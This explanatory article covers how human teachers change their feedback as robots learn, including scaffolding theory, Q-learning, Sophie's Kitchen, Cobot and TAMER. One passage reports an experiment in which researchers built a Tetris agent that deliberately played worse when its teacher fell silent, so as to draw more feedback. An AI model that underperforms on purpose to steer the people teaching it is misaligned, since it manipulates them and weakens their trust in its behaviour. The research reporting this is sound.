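# How human teachers change their feedback as a robot learns

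## What scaffolding is, and what a learning robot assumes about its teacher

People can teach a robot by watching it try a task and telling it how it is doing. They may press a "good" or a "bad" button, give a score, call out a hint or show the movement themselves, and a learning algorithm uses each signal to change the robot's behaviour. Researchers have studied such teachers since the mid-2000s, partly in the hope that people with no programming skills could train robots at home. They have also looked at whether people teach differently as the robot gets better.

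An imagined case shows how a teacher's feedback could change. A woman is training a small cleaning robot to cross a room, pick up a patch of dirt and leave by the door without breaking the vases on the floor. On its early tries the robot turns in circles and knocks things over. Then it finds by chance a route that works, going along the wall, round the far vase and back to the dirt. This route is twice as long as it needs to be, but she presses "good". Forty tries later, the robot has found the direct route and used it several times, but now it takes the long one again. She presses "bad". The room and the robot's movements are the same both times, and only the robot's past performance is different.

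Another person would easily understand that her praise marked progress and her criticism meant the robot could do better by now. A standard learning algorithm, however, treats the two button presses as conflicting measurements of a single quantity, the route's value. Researchers know a good deal about whether real teachers behave like her, but much less about whether this helps or hurts the robot's learning.

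### Help that moves with the learner

The idea of fitting help to a learner's progress comes from research on children. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, described how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid. They used "scaffolding" to mean support that lets a child or novice do something that "would be beyond his unassisted efforts". Rogoff (1990), in *Apprenticeship in Thinking*, summarises the six functions they gave it: the tutor gets the child interested in the task, reduces the number of steps, keeps the child working towards the goal, points out where the child's work differs from the right solution, controls frustration, and demonstrates how to do the task. A teacher who has only a "good" or "bad" button can perform the fourth function fairly well but can hardly perform most of the others.

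*The Why?* (Wood, 2021), the text of a 2002 keynote, describes five levels of help a tutor can give. At level 1 the tutor says something general, such as "You have a go". At level 2 the tutor names something specific to look for, perhaps the next biggest blocks, and at level 3 also points at it. At level 4 the tutor prepares the next step so that the child has only a narrow choice left, and at level 5 the tutor performs the step while the child watches. If the child fails with one level of help, the tutor immediately offers more, and if the child succeeds, the tutor offers less the next time. A child who needed pointing to find a block should therefore get only a verbal hint or encouragement when the same problem comes up again.

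As the learner keeps succeeding, the teacher gradually reduces help towards nothing, which is called fading. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) treats fading as part of what "scaffolding" means. On this view, the support lasts only until the child can manage alone, and a parent who continued it after that would seem odd.

Scaffolding soon became tied to the zone of proximal development, an idea of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The zone is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance from an adult or a more able peer. Pea notes that two children with the same score on a solo test can have different zones, because one gets much further than the other with help. A tutor can use the zone to choose tasks. A child doesn't need help with a task they have already mastered, and can't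 do a task beyond the zone even with help.

Wood calls this kind of tutoring an ideal that is almost impossible to reach in practice, and observes that tutors whose hint has failed often just repeat it with more detail. Whether it helps children learn better is also less certain than its fame suggests. The best-known evidence is a 1978 experiment by Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton, with 32 children, eight to a method. It compared giving more help after failure and less after success with three less responsive methods, and found a very large advantage for the first. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and found no benefit when the children then worked on their own. The new tutors followed their instructions about as closely as the old ones (68.9% of the time, against 70%), so sloppy tutoring is unlikely to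 explain the difference. Hendrick's blog essay on the replication, *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, offers a likelier explanation, which is that the original eight scaffolded children were unusual. They had attempted the task far more often than their modern counterparts, while the other three groups performed much as they had in 1978.

Results from classrooms are mixed too. *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom* (van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, 2015) followed 30 teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15 working in small groups. After allowing for how hard the students tried, closely fitted help did more for achievement when teachers stepped in rarely. When teachers stepped in often, loosely fitted help did better. According to Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit thinks the simple rule leaves out timing and dosage,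 but she does not conclude that scaffolding never works. Still, an engineer cannot treat it as settled that a scaffolding teacher is a better teacher, even for human learners.

### How the field defines a robot's teacher

In March 2026, nineteen researchers published *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues), a joint attempt to define the field. It sets four minimum conditions: at least one robot interacts with at least one human; the robot gets better at some task because of the interaction; the human's actions influence the robot; and the robot's actions influence what the human does next. A robot that runs a ready-made program for reading people's moods qualifies only if the program keeps learning from how people respond to the robot.

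The last condition matters most here, because it makes the teacher's reaction to the learner part of the definition. Baraka and colleagues also report that people tend to teach robots with strategies like those they use on children, and that they adjust their input to the learner's current level. Yet they complain that current algorithms often treat the teacher as a static and reliable source of information. In *Advancing Human-Robot Collaboration*, a short position paper, Beierling, Loos and colleagues make the stronger criticism that learning systems often wrongly treat scaffolding as noise and discard it. The reason lies in how these algorithms use a signal.

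### Reinforcement learning in one rule

Many of these robots use reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. In *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), for example, a cleaning robot moves about a floor of eight by eight squares, with vases to avoid, two patches of dirt and an exit. The program gives a reward of 1 for each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit. The state is the robot's situation at a given moment, here where it stands and which dirt is left. An action is a move it can make from that state. The policy is the robot's current rule for choosing an action in each state. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) defines it as a mapping from perceived state to behaviour.

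Rewards that arrive later count for less. The designer picks a discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, and each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.59 now if it is five steps away and 0.35 if it is ten steps away. This gives the robot a reason to prefer the short route even if nobody punishes it for taking the long one.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a simple way to learn from such rewards. The robot keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the robot takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each move it corrects one entry:

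Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the state it has landed in, and the "max" term is the highest value in the table for any action a′ it could take from there. The term in brackets is the gap between what the move turned out to be worth and the value predicted in the table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the robot corrects in each update.

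Suppose every entry starts at zero and α is 0.5. The robot steps onto the dirt and receives a reward of 1, so the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it moves into the square from which it took that step, it receives no reward, but its new state now has a value of 0.5, so the entry for this earlier move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over many runs, value spreads backwards from the rewards along the paths that lead to them, and the robot comes to follow the increasing values.

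The simplest way to put a human into this scheme is to let the button supply r, with "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1. Baraka and colleagues list two other ways to interpret a press. An algorithm can treat it as a label to predict, as in ordinary supervised learning, or as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than what the learner would currently do (the advantage).

### The assumption that reward stands still

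In the standard theory, the reward for an action in a given state may vary at random, but the odds do not change over time or depend on what the learner did earlier. The usual proof that Q-learning arrives at the right values relies on this assumption. If the reward for an action drifts, the right values change while Q-learning is still estimating them.

The woman with the cleaning robot breaks the assumption. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the whole detour as one action that ends the run, so that no later reward counts. Her early praise has brought the detour's value close to +1, but now she presses "bad" each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value stays above zero for six criticisms and drops below it on the seventh. A learner that kept a plain average of all its feedback would need as many criticisms as it had received praises to bring the value down to zero. If she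 persists, the value sinks towards −1, which is also the robot's stored value for knocking over a vase, even though she meant that the detour was worse than the robot's recent performance.

Under the advantage reading, the two signals don't contradict each other. The detour was better than the robot's average early on and worse than its average later, so a positive signal followed by a negative one is correct. The choice between algorithms therefore depends partly on whether people judge an action by the task alone, which is a fixed standard, or against the learner's own earlier behaviour, which is a relative one. Relative feedback is policy-dependent, because the same action gets a different response as the learner's policy changes.

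### What can change, and what only seems to

A teacher's feedback can change in amount, in its balance of praise and blame, and in form. The amount is how many signals the teacher gives for the same number of actions, and it can fall to zero. Baraka and colleagues distinguish four forms of feedback, which are demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings of several attempts, and a spoken sentence can mix them. For most of the experiments on changing teachers, it is enough to distinguish evaluative feedback, which judges what the learner did, from instruction, which tells it what to do or how the task works. Amount, balance and form can change separately. For example, a teacher might talk less and less while keeping the same balance of praise and blame.

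It is tempting to plot any of these against time and read a slope as adaptation. This is a mistake. Imagine a teacher with an entirely fixed standard, who praises every right action and criticises every wrong one. When the learner is right 30% of the time, 30% of the feedback is praise. When it is right 90% of the time, 90% is. The share of praise has tripled and the teacher has not changed at all. Other unchanging rules mimic the other kinds of change just as easily:

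| The teacher's rule, which never changes | Learner right in 30 of 100 actions | Learner right in 90 of 100 actions | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise right actions, criticise wrong ones | 30 praises, 70 criticisms | 90 praises, 10 criticisms | The teacher grows kinder |
| Comment on mistakes only | 70 comments | 10 comments | The teacher fades |
| Praise right actions, explain after wrong ones | 30 praises, 70 instructions | 90 praises, 10 instructions | The teacher moves from instructing to praising |

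The share of actions that earn praise in a given state is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × P(praise | a), where π(a) is how often the learner's current policy picks the action and P(praise | a) is how likely the teacher is to praise it. Because learning changes π and a relative standard changes P, a count of praises per minute cannot separate the two effects.

The opposite error is also possible. If the woman demands shorter routes as fast as the robot finds them, the share of her feedback that is praise may stay the same throughout the session even though her standard keeps rising.

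A teacher who comments only on mistakes is scaffolding in a loose sense, since the help shrinks as the learner improves, and this may be just as good for the learner. But the teacher responds to any particular action the same way on the last day as on the first, so the standard algorithm's assumption of a stable reward still holds. Only a change in P breaks that assumption.

To show such a change, a researcher has to hold the action constant and vary the learner's history. One group of teachers might watch the robot make mistakes and then take the detour, while another group watches it take the direct route several times and then the same detour. If the researcher assigns teachers to the groups at random and the two groups respond differently to the detour, the history must be the cause. Comparing one teacher's early and late responses to the same action gives weaker evidence, because over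 a session teachers also get tired or frustrated, as Baraka and colleagues point out, and they learn how the robot reacts.

Hilpert and colleagues removed the interaction to avoid that last effect. They argue that people in live sessions adjust their signals to compensate for the robot's quirks, so what researchers record is partly a workaround. Instead, they showed 34 people videos of the cleaning robot and of a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine, in early, middle and late stages of training, and asked each time how they would help. In some of the 204 answers, participants compared the robot with its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), and in others they judged it against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). Both standards evidently come naturally to people. But nobody in the study taught a robot, and the robots' actions changed from clip to clip along with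 their histories, so the answers cannot show that a person would respond differently to the same action at two points in training. Showing that requires an experiment that separates the action from the robot's history, such as the one James MacGlashan and colleagues ran with a virtual dog in 2017. They found that feedback on the same behaviour did depend on what the dog had done before.

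## Sophie's Kitchen: praise, guidance and a changing picture of the learner

By 2006, eleven years before the dog experiment, engineers had already built robots and game characters that took their rewards from a person. Most had assumed that a person's reward works like any other reward from the environment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), at the MIT Media Lab, were to their knowledge the first to test this assumption. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, they used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen to study what untrained people do when they can reward a learning robot as they please.

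### How the game worked

Sophie is a simulated robot in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and she can hold only one thing at a time. To bake a cake she must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006), lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

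Sophie learns by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. She picks the action with the highest value in her table, and chooses at random when several are about equally good. Over a task of 28 actions, the discount shrinks a reward of 1 for the finished cake to 0.75 to the power of 27, or about 0.0004, at the first action. The cake alone therefore gives Sophie almost no reason to prefer a good opening move, so she depends mostly on rewards along the way.

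Those rewards came mainly from the players. They dragged the mouse up to make a green box, which sent a positive message, or down to make a red box, which sent a negative one. The size of the box set the reward between −1 and 1. Players could send a message at any moment, and Sophie carried on without waiting for it. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The learning algorithm treated these messages like any others, so the researchers could see what players wanted to comment on without changing how Sophie learned. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, counted as disasters, after which the game sent its own negative reward and started a new run.

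Eighteen people played. Their average rating of their experience with machine learning was 3.7 out of 7, which is high for a study of ordinary users, though the ratings varied widely. The researchers told them that they could only give Sophie feedback, not tell her what to do. They trained her for as long as they liked, and the researchers paid them between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake she could then bake alone. All but one managed to teach her. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some analyses cover only the 13 people who finished the task.

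In an early account of the project, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) had already identified three changes that would make Sophie better suited to her teachers: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour that reveals her internal state, and a response to errors. Each led to a further experiment.

### Rewards for the next action

In reinforcement learning, a reward refers to something the learner has already done, but many of Sophie's teachers used it for something she had yet to do. For eight players, fewer than half of the reward messages about an object concerned the one she had just handled. In interviews, many players said they had been trying to show her which object to use next.

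Thomaz and colleagues looked for a case in which they thought a positive message could only be guidance. When Sophie faces the shelf and there is an empty bowl on it, she has done nothing with the bowl that deserves praise. Yet 15 of the 18 players sent positive messages about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. The test isn't conclusive, because a player could have clicked on the bowl while praising Sophie for turning to the shelf. The instructions may also have encouraged pointing, since they explained a click on an object as "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". But the interviews fit the researchers' interpretation, and a large majority of players sent these messages.

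An anticipatory reward of this kind can reinforce the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put the empty bowl back on the shelf, and a player sends +1 about the bowl as an instruction to pick it up again. Q-learning treats the reward as an evaluation of her last action, so the value of putting the bowl back rises from 0 to 0.3. The next time Sophie is holding the bowl in the same situation, she will prefer to put it back.

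Thomaz's remedy was to let players right-click an object, which drew a yellow square around it. Sophie now paused for 1.5 seconds before each action to look for a square. If she received one, she chose at random among the actions involving that object. Ordinary rewards still changed her table as before. The square let a player point at things, which is the third of Wood's five levels of tutoring, but it often worked more like a command. When Sophie faced the full shelf with empty hands, she had seven possible actions, since she could pick up any of five objects or turn either way. If the player put a square on the bowl, she could only pick up the bowl.

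Thomaz first trained Sophie 20 times herself on a shortened task, ten times with the square and ten without, giving a reward after every action. She then compared ordinary players who had the square with others who could only give rewards. Judging by her statistics, there were 28 players in all.

| Average per training session | Thomaz, rewards only | Thomaz, with guidance | Ordinary players, rewards only | Ordinary players, with guidance |
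|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 152 | 93 | 816 | 368 |
| Failed runs | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed runs before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 44 | 26 | 124 | 63 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. With ordinary players, Sophie also spent 72% of her time in states on a reasonably short path to the cake when she received guidance, compared with 60% without it.

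The halved number of runs overstates how much faster Sophie learned. If we subtract the failures, players without guidance went on for nearly ten more runs and players with guidance for about three. Players decided when Sophie was ready, so guidance may have made them confident sooner as well as making her learn faster. Failures before the first success don't depend on when a player stops, and they fell by 41% with guidance. Thomaz describes random assignment for her later online experiments but not for this one, so the two groups of players may have differed from the start.

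The experiment shows that people with no training can give useful instruction once the learner has a way to use it. It doesn't show whether they scaffolded, because Thomaz reports totals for whole sessions. The same totals could come from players who pointed at every object until the end or from players who stopped pointing as Sophie learned the recipe. Any extra source of mostly correct instructions would probably have sped up her learning, even one that never changed.

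Later researchers kept a single feedback channel and changed how the robot interpreted it. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* starts from the observation that people scold a child or a dog for what it is about to do. The researchers worked with TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the human's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted value. They redesigned it to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones, and used it to teach Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, to navigate. A robot taught this way can learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one, provided the person can tell what it intends to do.

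### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. The researchers checked this period because they first suspected that her improvement explained the high share of praise, since even a teacher with a fixed standard praises more when the learner gets more right.

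This check rules out the simplest explanation, but a learner who cannot yet bake a cake may still do many things that look right. When a run begins, five of Sophie's seven possible actions pick up something the recipe needs, so a lenient teacher could praise about 70% of random opening moves without any bias. Other features of the game also raised the share of positive feedback. A player who used a green message to point at the next object added a positive reward whatever Sophie had just done. Because the game sent its own negative message after every disaster, players had less reason to criticise her worst mistakes.

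The researchers suggested that players were encouraging Sophie, treating her as a social being who needed motivation. Some players said in interviews that she would learn better from positive feedback, but this doesn't establish how many of their rewards were meant as encouragement. Thomaz and Breazeal reported better evidence in 2008, when they found that people were less likely to use the ordinary feedback channel for encouragement if they had a separate button for it. So at least some of the surplus praise was probably encouragement. If people are kind to robots for social reasons, the robot's looks may matter too. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) hypothesise in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* that a cute robot strengthens the bias toward praise. They also note that too much praise can keep a robot from reaching the best behaviour.

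The other suggested explanation was that criticism seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent lowers a number in its table after a red message, but nothing visible happens, and a player could easily conclude that Sophie was ignoring the criticism. Since the bias was there in the first quarter, players would have had to give up on criticism within several minutes of starting, which is possible in a session of about half an hour. If this explanation is right, a robot that visibly reacts to criticism should receive more of it.

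Thomaz built such a robot. In the new version, a message below −0.25 still lowered the value of the last action, but it also made Sophie reverse that action if she could. She turned back if she had turned, put down what she had picked up, and picked up what she had put down. She could not undo an action that used one object on another, such as adding eggs to a bowl.

If Sophie turns to the oven with the spoon in her hand and the player sends a red message, standard Q-learning makes her less likely to turn that way next time. But she is still at the oven with the spoon, and one of her possible next moves is to put it in. The undo response turns her away from the oven before she makes another move. It follows a general point that Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal make in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), that negative feedback concerns both what the learner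 has done and what it should do next.

For the test, 97 people played online, each randomly assigned to a version of the game. The online task was shorter, with no spoon or bowl, and took 5 to 15 minutes. With the undo response, failed runs fell from 6.9 to 4.4 per session, and failures before the first success fell from 6.4 to 3.9. Sophie reached her first cake after 165 actions instead of 209 and visited 42 states instead of 48. The total number of actions fell by 12%, a difference that could be due to chance.

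The undo response clearly worked as a way of using criticism, especially for a physical robot that must avoid frequent accidents. Thomaz had also expected it to even out the balance of praise and blame, which would have helped explain why people praise so much, but she reports only how well Sophie learned, not whether players criticised the robot more. Her experiment therefore did not test the prediction that a responsive robot attracts more criticism.

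A robot can respond sensibly to criticism without reversing its action. Leonardo, a humanoid robot that the same laboratory built for social interaction, took "Not quite" after a demonstration to mean that the task was unfinished. It waited for the teacher to lead it through the remaining steps, then added the completed version to its possible interpretations of the task. Thomaz demonstrated this with a few examples of switching coloured buttons on and off, but didn't compare it with other ways of handling criticism. Robots could thus interpret the same criticism differently, and one that undoes its work would hinder a teacher who wants to show it the remaining steps.

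### Teachers who gave more feedback as they went on

Players sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action over a whole session. The number rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the task, as it had in an earlier study of a different agent. By the third quarter, many players were sending about one message per action, and some sent more. Sophie registered only the latest message in each cycle, so extra ones had no effect.

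The researchers explain the rise as a change in players' mental models of how Sophie learns. She moves almost at random while she builds up her table, and the results often show only when she starts again after a failure. Many players described her as learning in stages, with large, sudden improvements. Several said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though she didn't react to it immediately.

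This account is plausible, and it would make the rise a response to the learner. However, the ratio could also have risen without any change in the teachers' habits. A player who comments on 95% of right actions but only 60% of wrong ones would send 0.71 messages per action when Sophie is right 30% of the time, and 0.92 when she is right 90% of the time. Players may also have become quicker with the mouse, which would raise the ratio because Sophie did not wait for them. The interviews suggest that some players did change their minds, but the counts are not enough to tell how much of the rise this caused.

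Whatever its cause, the rise is evidence against fading. It doesn't prove that Sophie's teachers never faded, because the researchers report the trend only for the first three quarters of training. Praise could have dropped in the last quarter, when Sophie could already do most of the task. Praise is also a different kind of help from the pointing and demonstrating that a tutor withdraws, so a teacher could stop instructing altogether and still say "good" after every step.

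This timing is bad for Q-learning because early rewards usually change Sophie's choices more than later ones. Early in training, her actions in most states have about the same value, so she chooses at random. One +1 for the right action raises its value to 0.3, and she will choose it the next time she is in that state unless an alternative has gained as much. If the player keeps praising the same action, its value rises to 0.51, then 0.66, then 0.76. The fifth reward adds only 0.07 and usually doesn't change what she does, because she already prefers that action. (These figures leave out any value coming back from later states.) Early rewards also have more time to spread backwards from actions near the oven to actions at the shelf.

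People want to see that their feedback works before they put much effort into it, but the learner needs most of that effort before it can show progress. Thomaz and colleagues infer this difficulty from how the algorithm works. They did not compare players who gave most of their feedback early with players who gave it late, and 17 of the 18 players succeeded anyway, so we can't tell from the study how much the late rewards hurt learning.

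The clearest sign that players adapted to Sophie is their use of messages about objects. Many players tried these messages in the first quarter and had largely stopped by the last. They told the interviewer that the messages "did not seem to be working", and they were right, since the algorithm treated them like any other reward. Sophie's improvement cannot easily explain the change, because players could have kept commenting on particular objects whether she was doing well or badly. The players had worked out something true about how Sophie learned and changed the form of their feedback to match. This is not scaffolding in the usual sense, because they were not adapting to how much she had learned.

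Players had been using these messages to give guidance, and the guidance experiment shows that Sophie could have made good use of it. But she ignored the messages, so players stopped sending them. A researcher who looked only at the last quarter of training would have concluded that people have little interest in guiding a robot.

### Showing the teacher where help is needed

If teachers act on their picture of the learner, a robot could get better teaching by making that picture more accurate. Thomaz tried this by giving Sophie a gaze. Before each action, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of the actions she rated as about equally good. She looked at several objects when she was unsure and at most one when she knew what to do, so players could see her options and her doubt. The looking got shorter as she learned.

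Thomaz ran the game online and compared players who had the guidance button and saw Sophie's gaze with players who had only the button. Judging by the statistics, her test covered 53 people. Thomaz calculated the share of each player's guidance that came when Sophie had three or more equally good options, and the share that came when Sophie had three or fewer. Moments with exactly three options count in both groups, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

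The share of guidance given when Sophie was unsure rose from 36% without the gaze to 48% with it, while the share given when she was fairly sure fell from 85% to 79%. Both changes were statistically significant, though players in both groups gave most of their guidance when she had few options to choose from.

Of all the Sophie experiments, this one comes closest to scaffolding, because it measures whether people give more help when the learner needs it. Thomaz concludes that they do if they can see the need. But players may have clicked more because they had more time, even if they didn't understand what Sophie's gaze meant. The gaze took one second per object, and the online kitchen had only three objects, so Sophie could look around for up to three seconds when she was unsure, but acted after a second or less when she was confident. Without the gaze, the pause was always the same length.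 Players who saw the gaze therefore had extra time to click at exactly the moments when Thomaz expected more clicks. A version in which Sophie waited just as long without moving her head would have separated the two explanations.

Thomaz measured when teachers gave guidance here, not how fast Sophie learned. She also didn't report whether guidance declined over a session as Sophie's hesitation did. Such a decline would have shown fading directly.

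In another experiment, people taught the robot Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half the people, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes, shrugged when it was confused, and blinked and shifted its posture. For the others, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point, and showed what it knew only when asked. Thomaz excluded three people because of malfunctions or because they lost track of the task, which left nine in each group.

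The expressive robot's teachers finished in 105 seconds on average and the plain robot's in 176, but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. Among sessions with at least two errors, Thomaz found a much larger gap, with averages of 112 seconds for the expressive robot and 293 for the plain one. This result is also uncertain, because her averages imply that it compares six people with four, and because the robot's behaviour may have affected the number of errors, in which case the groups were not formed independently of the treatment. In sessions with one error or none, the plain robot's teachers were slightly quicker, averaging 82 seconds against 90.

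The difference in checking is more convincing because it is based on all 18 people. To check whether the robot had learned a button's name, teachers asked it to point to the button. They did this 6.9 times on average with the plain robot and 1.4 times with the expressive one, whose eyes usually showed them which button it had identified.

The videos also show that these teachers tended to keep pointing until Leonardo looked at the button, and lowered their hand when it looked back at them. If someone wanted to name the blue button but saw that the robot was still looking at the red one, they would quickly point to the red one and name that instead. They fitted their help to what the robot had taken in at that moment, as a tutor does with a child, but a lesson of about two minutes gives a teacher little chance to withdraw that help.

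## When teachers fall silent: reading the absence of feedback

Sophie's players sent more feedback as training went on, but other teachers have sent less and less, leaving the learner to interpret their silence. A silent teacher may be content, bored, tired or out of the room, and a teacher who never criticises may be silent because the learner has just made a mistake. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out a problem with scoring praise as +1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0. A score of 0 gives the learner a reason to keep the action, because it is better than −1, but also a reason to try another, because it is worse than +1.

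### Cobot's five months in a chat room

LambdaMOO was an online world made of text, where people chatted as they moved between the rooms of a mansion. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describe a program called Cobot that spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with between five and twenty users. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could keep quiet, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. (In a roll call, a local word game, one person announces an opinion and everyone who shares it joins in.)

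Users could type a command to reward or punish Cobot, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal. Cobot attributed all feedback to the most recent of its nine actions. It learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of the users present, so that one keen trainer could not determine all of its behavior.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 people, of whom 218 responded 20 times or fewer. Researchers normally judge a reinforcement learner by its average reward, and Cobot's average fell, as did the total amount of feedback, praise and blame combined.

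Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. Tastes may have drifted, because LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and a joke that amused them at first could later annoy them. Satisfied users may also have stopped bothering to reward good behaviour or punish the occasional mistake. The evidence for satisfaction comes from two of the most active trainers. User M, who gave feedback 594 times, loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and S's policy chose these 38% of the time, compared with 11% if choosing at random. When either user was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences, and both users gave less feedback as the months passed.

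M's record fits the satisfaction account well. S's fits it less well, since even under the policy learned for S alone, Cobot would usually have taken an action other than S's favourite. Isbell and colleagues also don't report how often M and S visited the room, so some of the decline may just be due to fewer visits. Cobot's record does show that a learner's average reward can fall while its behaviour moves closer to what its teachers want.

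### How TAMER handles a missing signal

The experience with Cobot was part of the reason why Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, thought that a person's feedback was a moving target. They suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, though they had not tested this. Their algorithm, TAMER, starts from a different view of feedback from that of Q-learning. A person who judges a move has already considered its later consequences, so the learner has no need to add up future rewards. After every action, TAMER goes through the same steps:

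1. It adds up the feedback that has arrived since the previous step.
2. If the total is not zero, it compares the total with the feedback it had predicted and adjusts its model to reduce the error. If the total is zero, it leaves the model alone.
3. It looks at the new situation and predicts the feedback for every possible action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

TAMER needs no random exploration in most tasks, because a trainer who dislikes an action can criticise it until TAMER predicts worse feedback for it than for another action. When actions follow each other too quickly for a person to judge each one, TAMER spreads the feedback over the last few.

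In the game Tetris, where falling pieces have to fill complete lines, TAMER predicts feedback from 46 features of a placement. Suppose it used only two, with weights of +0.5 for each completed line and −0.5 for each hole left underneath. For a placement that completes one line and leaves one hole, it predicts 0. The trainer gives −2, so the error is −2. With a step size of 0.1, both weights fall by 0.2, to +0.3 for a line and −0.7 for a hole. The trainer may have objected only to the hole, but TAMER needs feedback on other placements to separate the effects of the two features.

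Knox and Stone skip the update after silence because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left, satisfied with the result. This protects a finished skill when the teacher stops giving feedback altogether. The skill is harder to protect when the teacher stops praising good placements but still criticises bad ones, because all the new evidence is then negative. Some of it lowers the weights of features that good placements share, as it did with the completed line above. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give an example of a robot unlearning a behaviour under TAMER when praise tapers off.

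### An agent that misbehaves when ignored

In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues used TAMER and Tetris to study how often people give feedback. Their leading hypothesis was that teachers would cut their feedback sharply once the agent played reasonably well, and that this might harm its learning. If so, it might be better to trick people into thinking they weren't teaching.

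Twenty-seven students were told that the agent was learning from their feedback, and 30 others that they were criticising a recording of a learning agent. In reality the agent learned from both groups. Over 720 placements, the groups did not differ significantly in how much feedback they gave or how that amount changed over time, and the agents learned about equally well. A Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" in the overall amount of feedback by 4.7 to 1.

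This is some evidence against deliberate fading, since people who believe they are watching a recording have no learner to withdraw help from. But the students had little room to fade their feedback, because they were instructed to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. Both groups gave a lot of feedback. In the next experiment, the researchers asked people to respond only when they felt it was necessary.

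That experiment tested whether an agent could win back its teacher's attention by playing badly. In one group, TAMER always chose the placement with the highest prediction. In a "reactive" group, it tended to choose worse placements when its teacher's recent feedback was sparse. The measure of recent feedback weighted each move five times as heavily as the one before it, so one silence after a long run of responses lowered it from 1 to 0.2. In a "yoked" group, each agent's misbehaviour followed the feedback of a matched teacher in the reactive group, so it was unrelated to its own teacher's silence.

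Among all 79 teachers, the three groups did not differ significantly in how much feedback they gave. The misbehaving agents also learned less. When the researchers froze what each agent had learned and let it play its best in 20 games, the agents that had always played their best during training still cleared significantly more lines.

Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that misbehaviour can increase feedback, based on a second analysis of only the successful teachers. They reasoned that deliberate mistakes stand out only if the agent normally plays well. In this analysis, the reactive group gave more feedback than the group with well-behaved agents, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The analysis also kept 16 of the 19 teachers of well-behaved agents but only 10 of 30 in each of the other groups, partly because dropping one member of a matched pair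 meant dropping the other. The remaining teachers in each group may therefore have differed in more than their agents' behaviour. Even if the increase is real, the extra feedback did not visibly help. The researchers suggest that it mostly taught the agents to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, or that frustrated teachers gave worse feedback.

### Fatigue, boredom or fading

MacGlashan and colleagues note that a teacher's declining feedback could be a response to the learner's policy, but could equally be fatigue. Boredom with a familiar behaviour, as in LambdaMOO, is another possibility, and so is the fixed rule of commenting only on mistakes. All of them produce a falling count of signals, but they make different predictions about particular moments in training:

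| Why feedback declines | A right action the learner has mastered | A new mistake late in training | After the teacher has rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher fades praise deliberately | Less praise than at first | Feedback returns | Praise stays low |
| The teacher only ever comments on mistakes | Silence, as at first | Feedback, as at first | No change |
| The teacher is tired | Less praise than at first | Less criticism than at first | Both recover |
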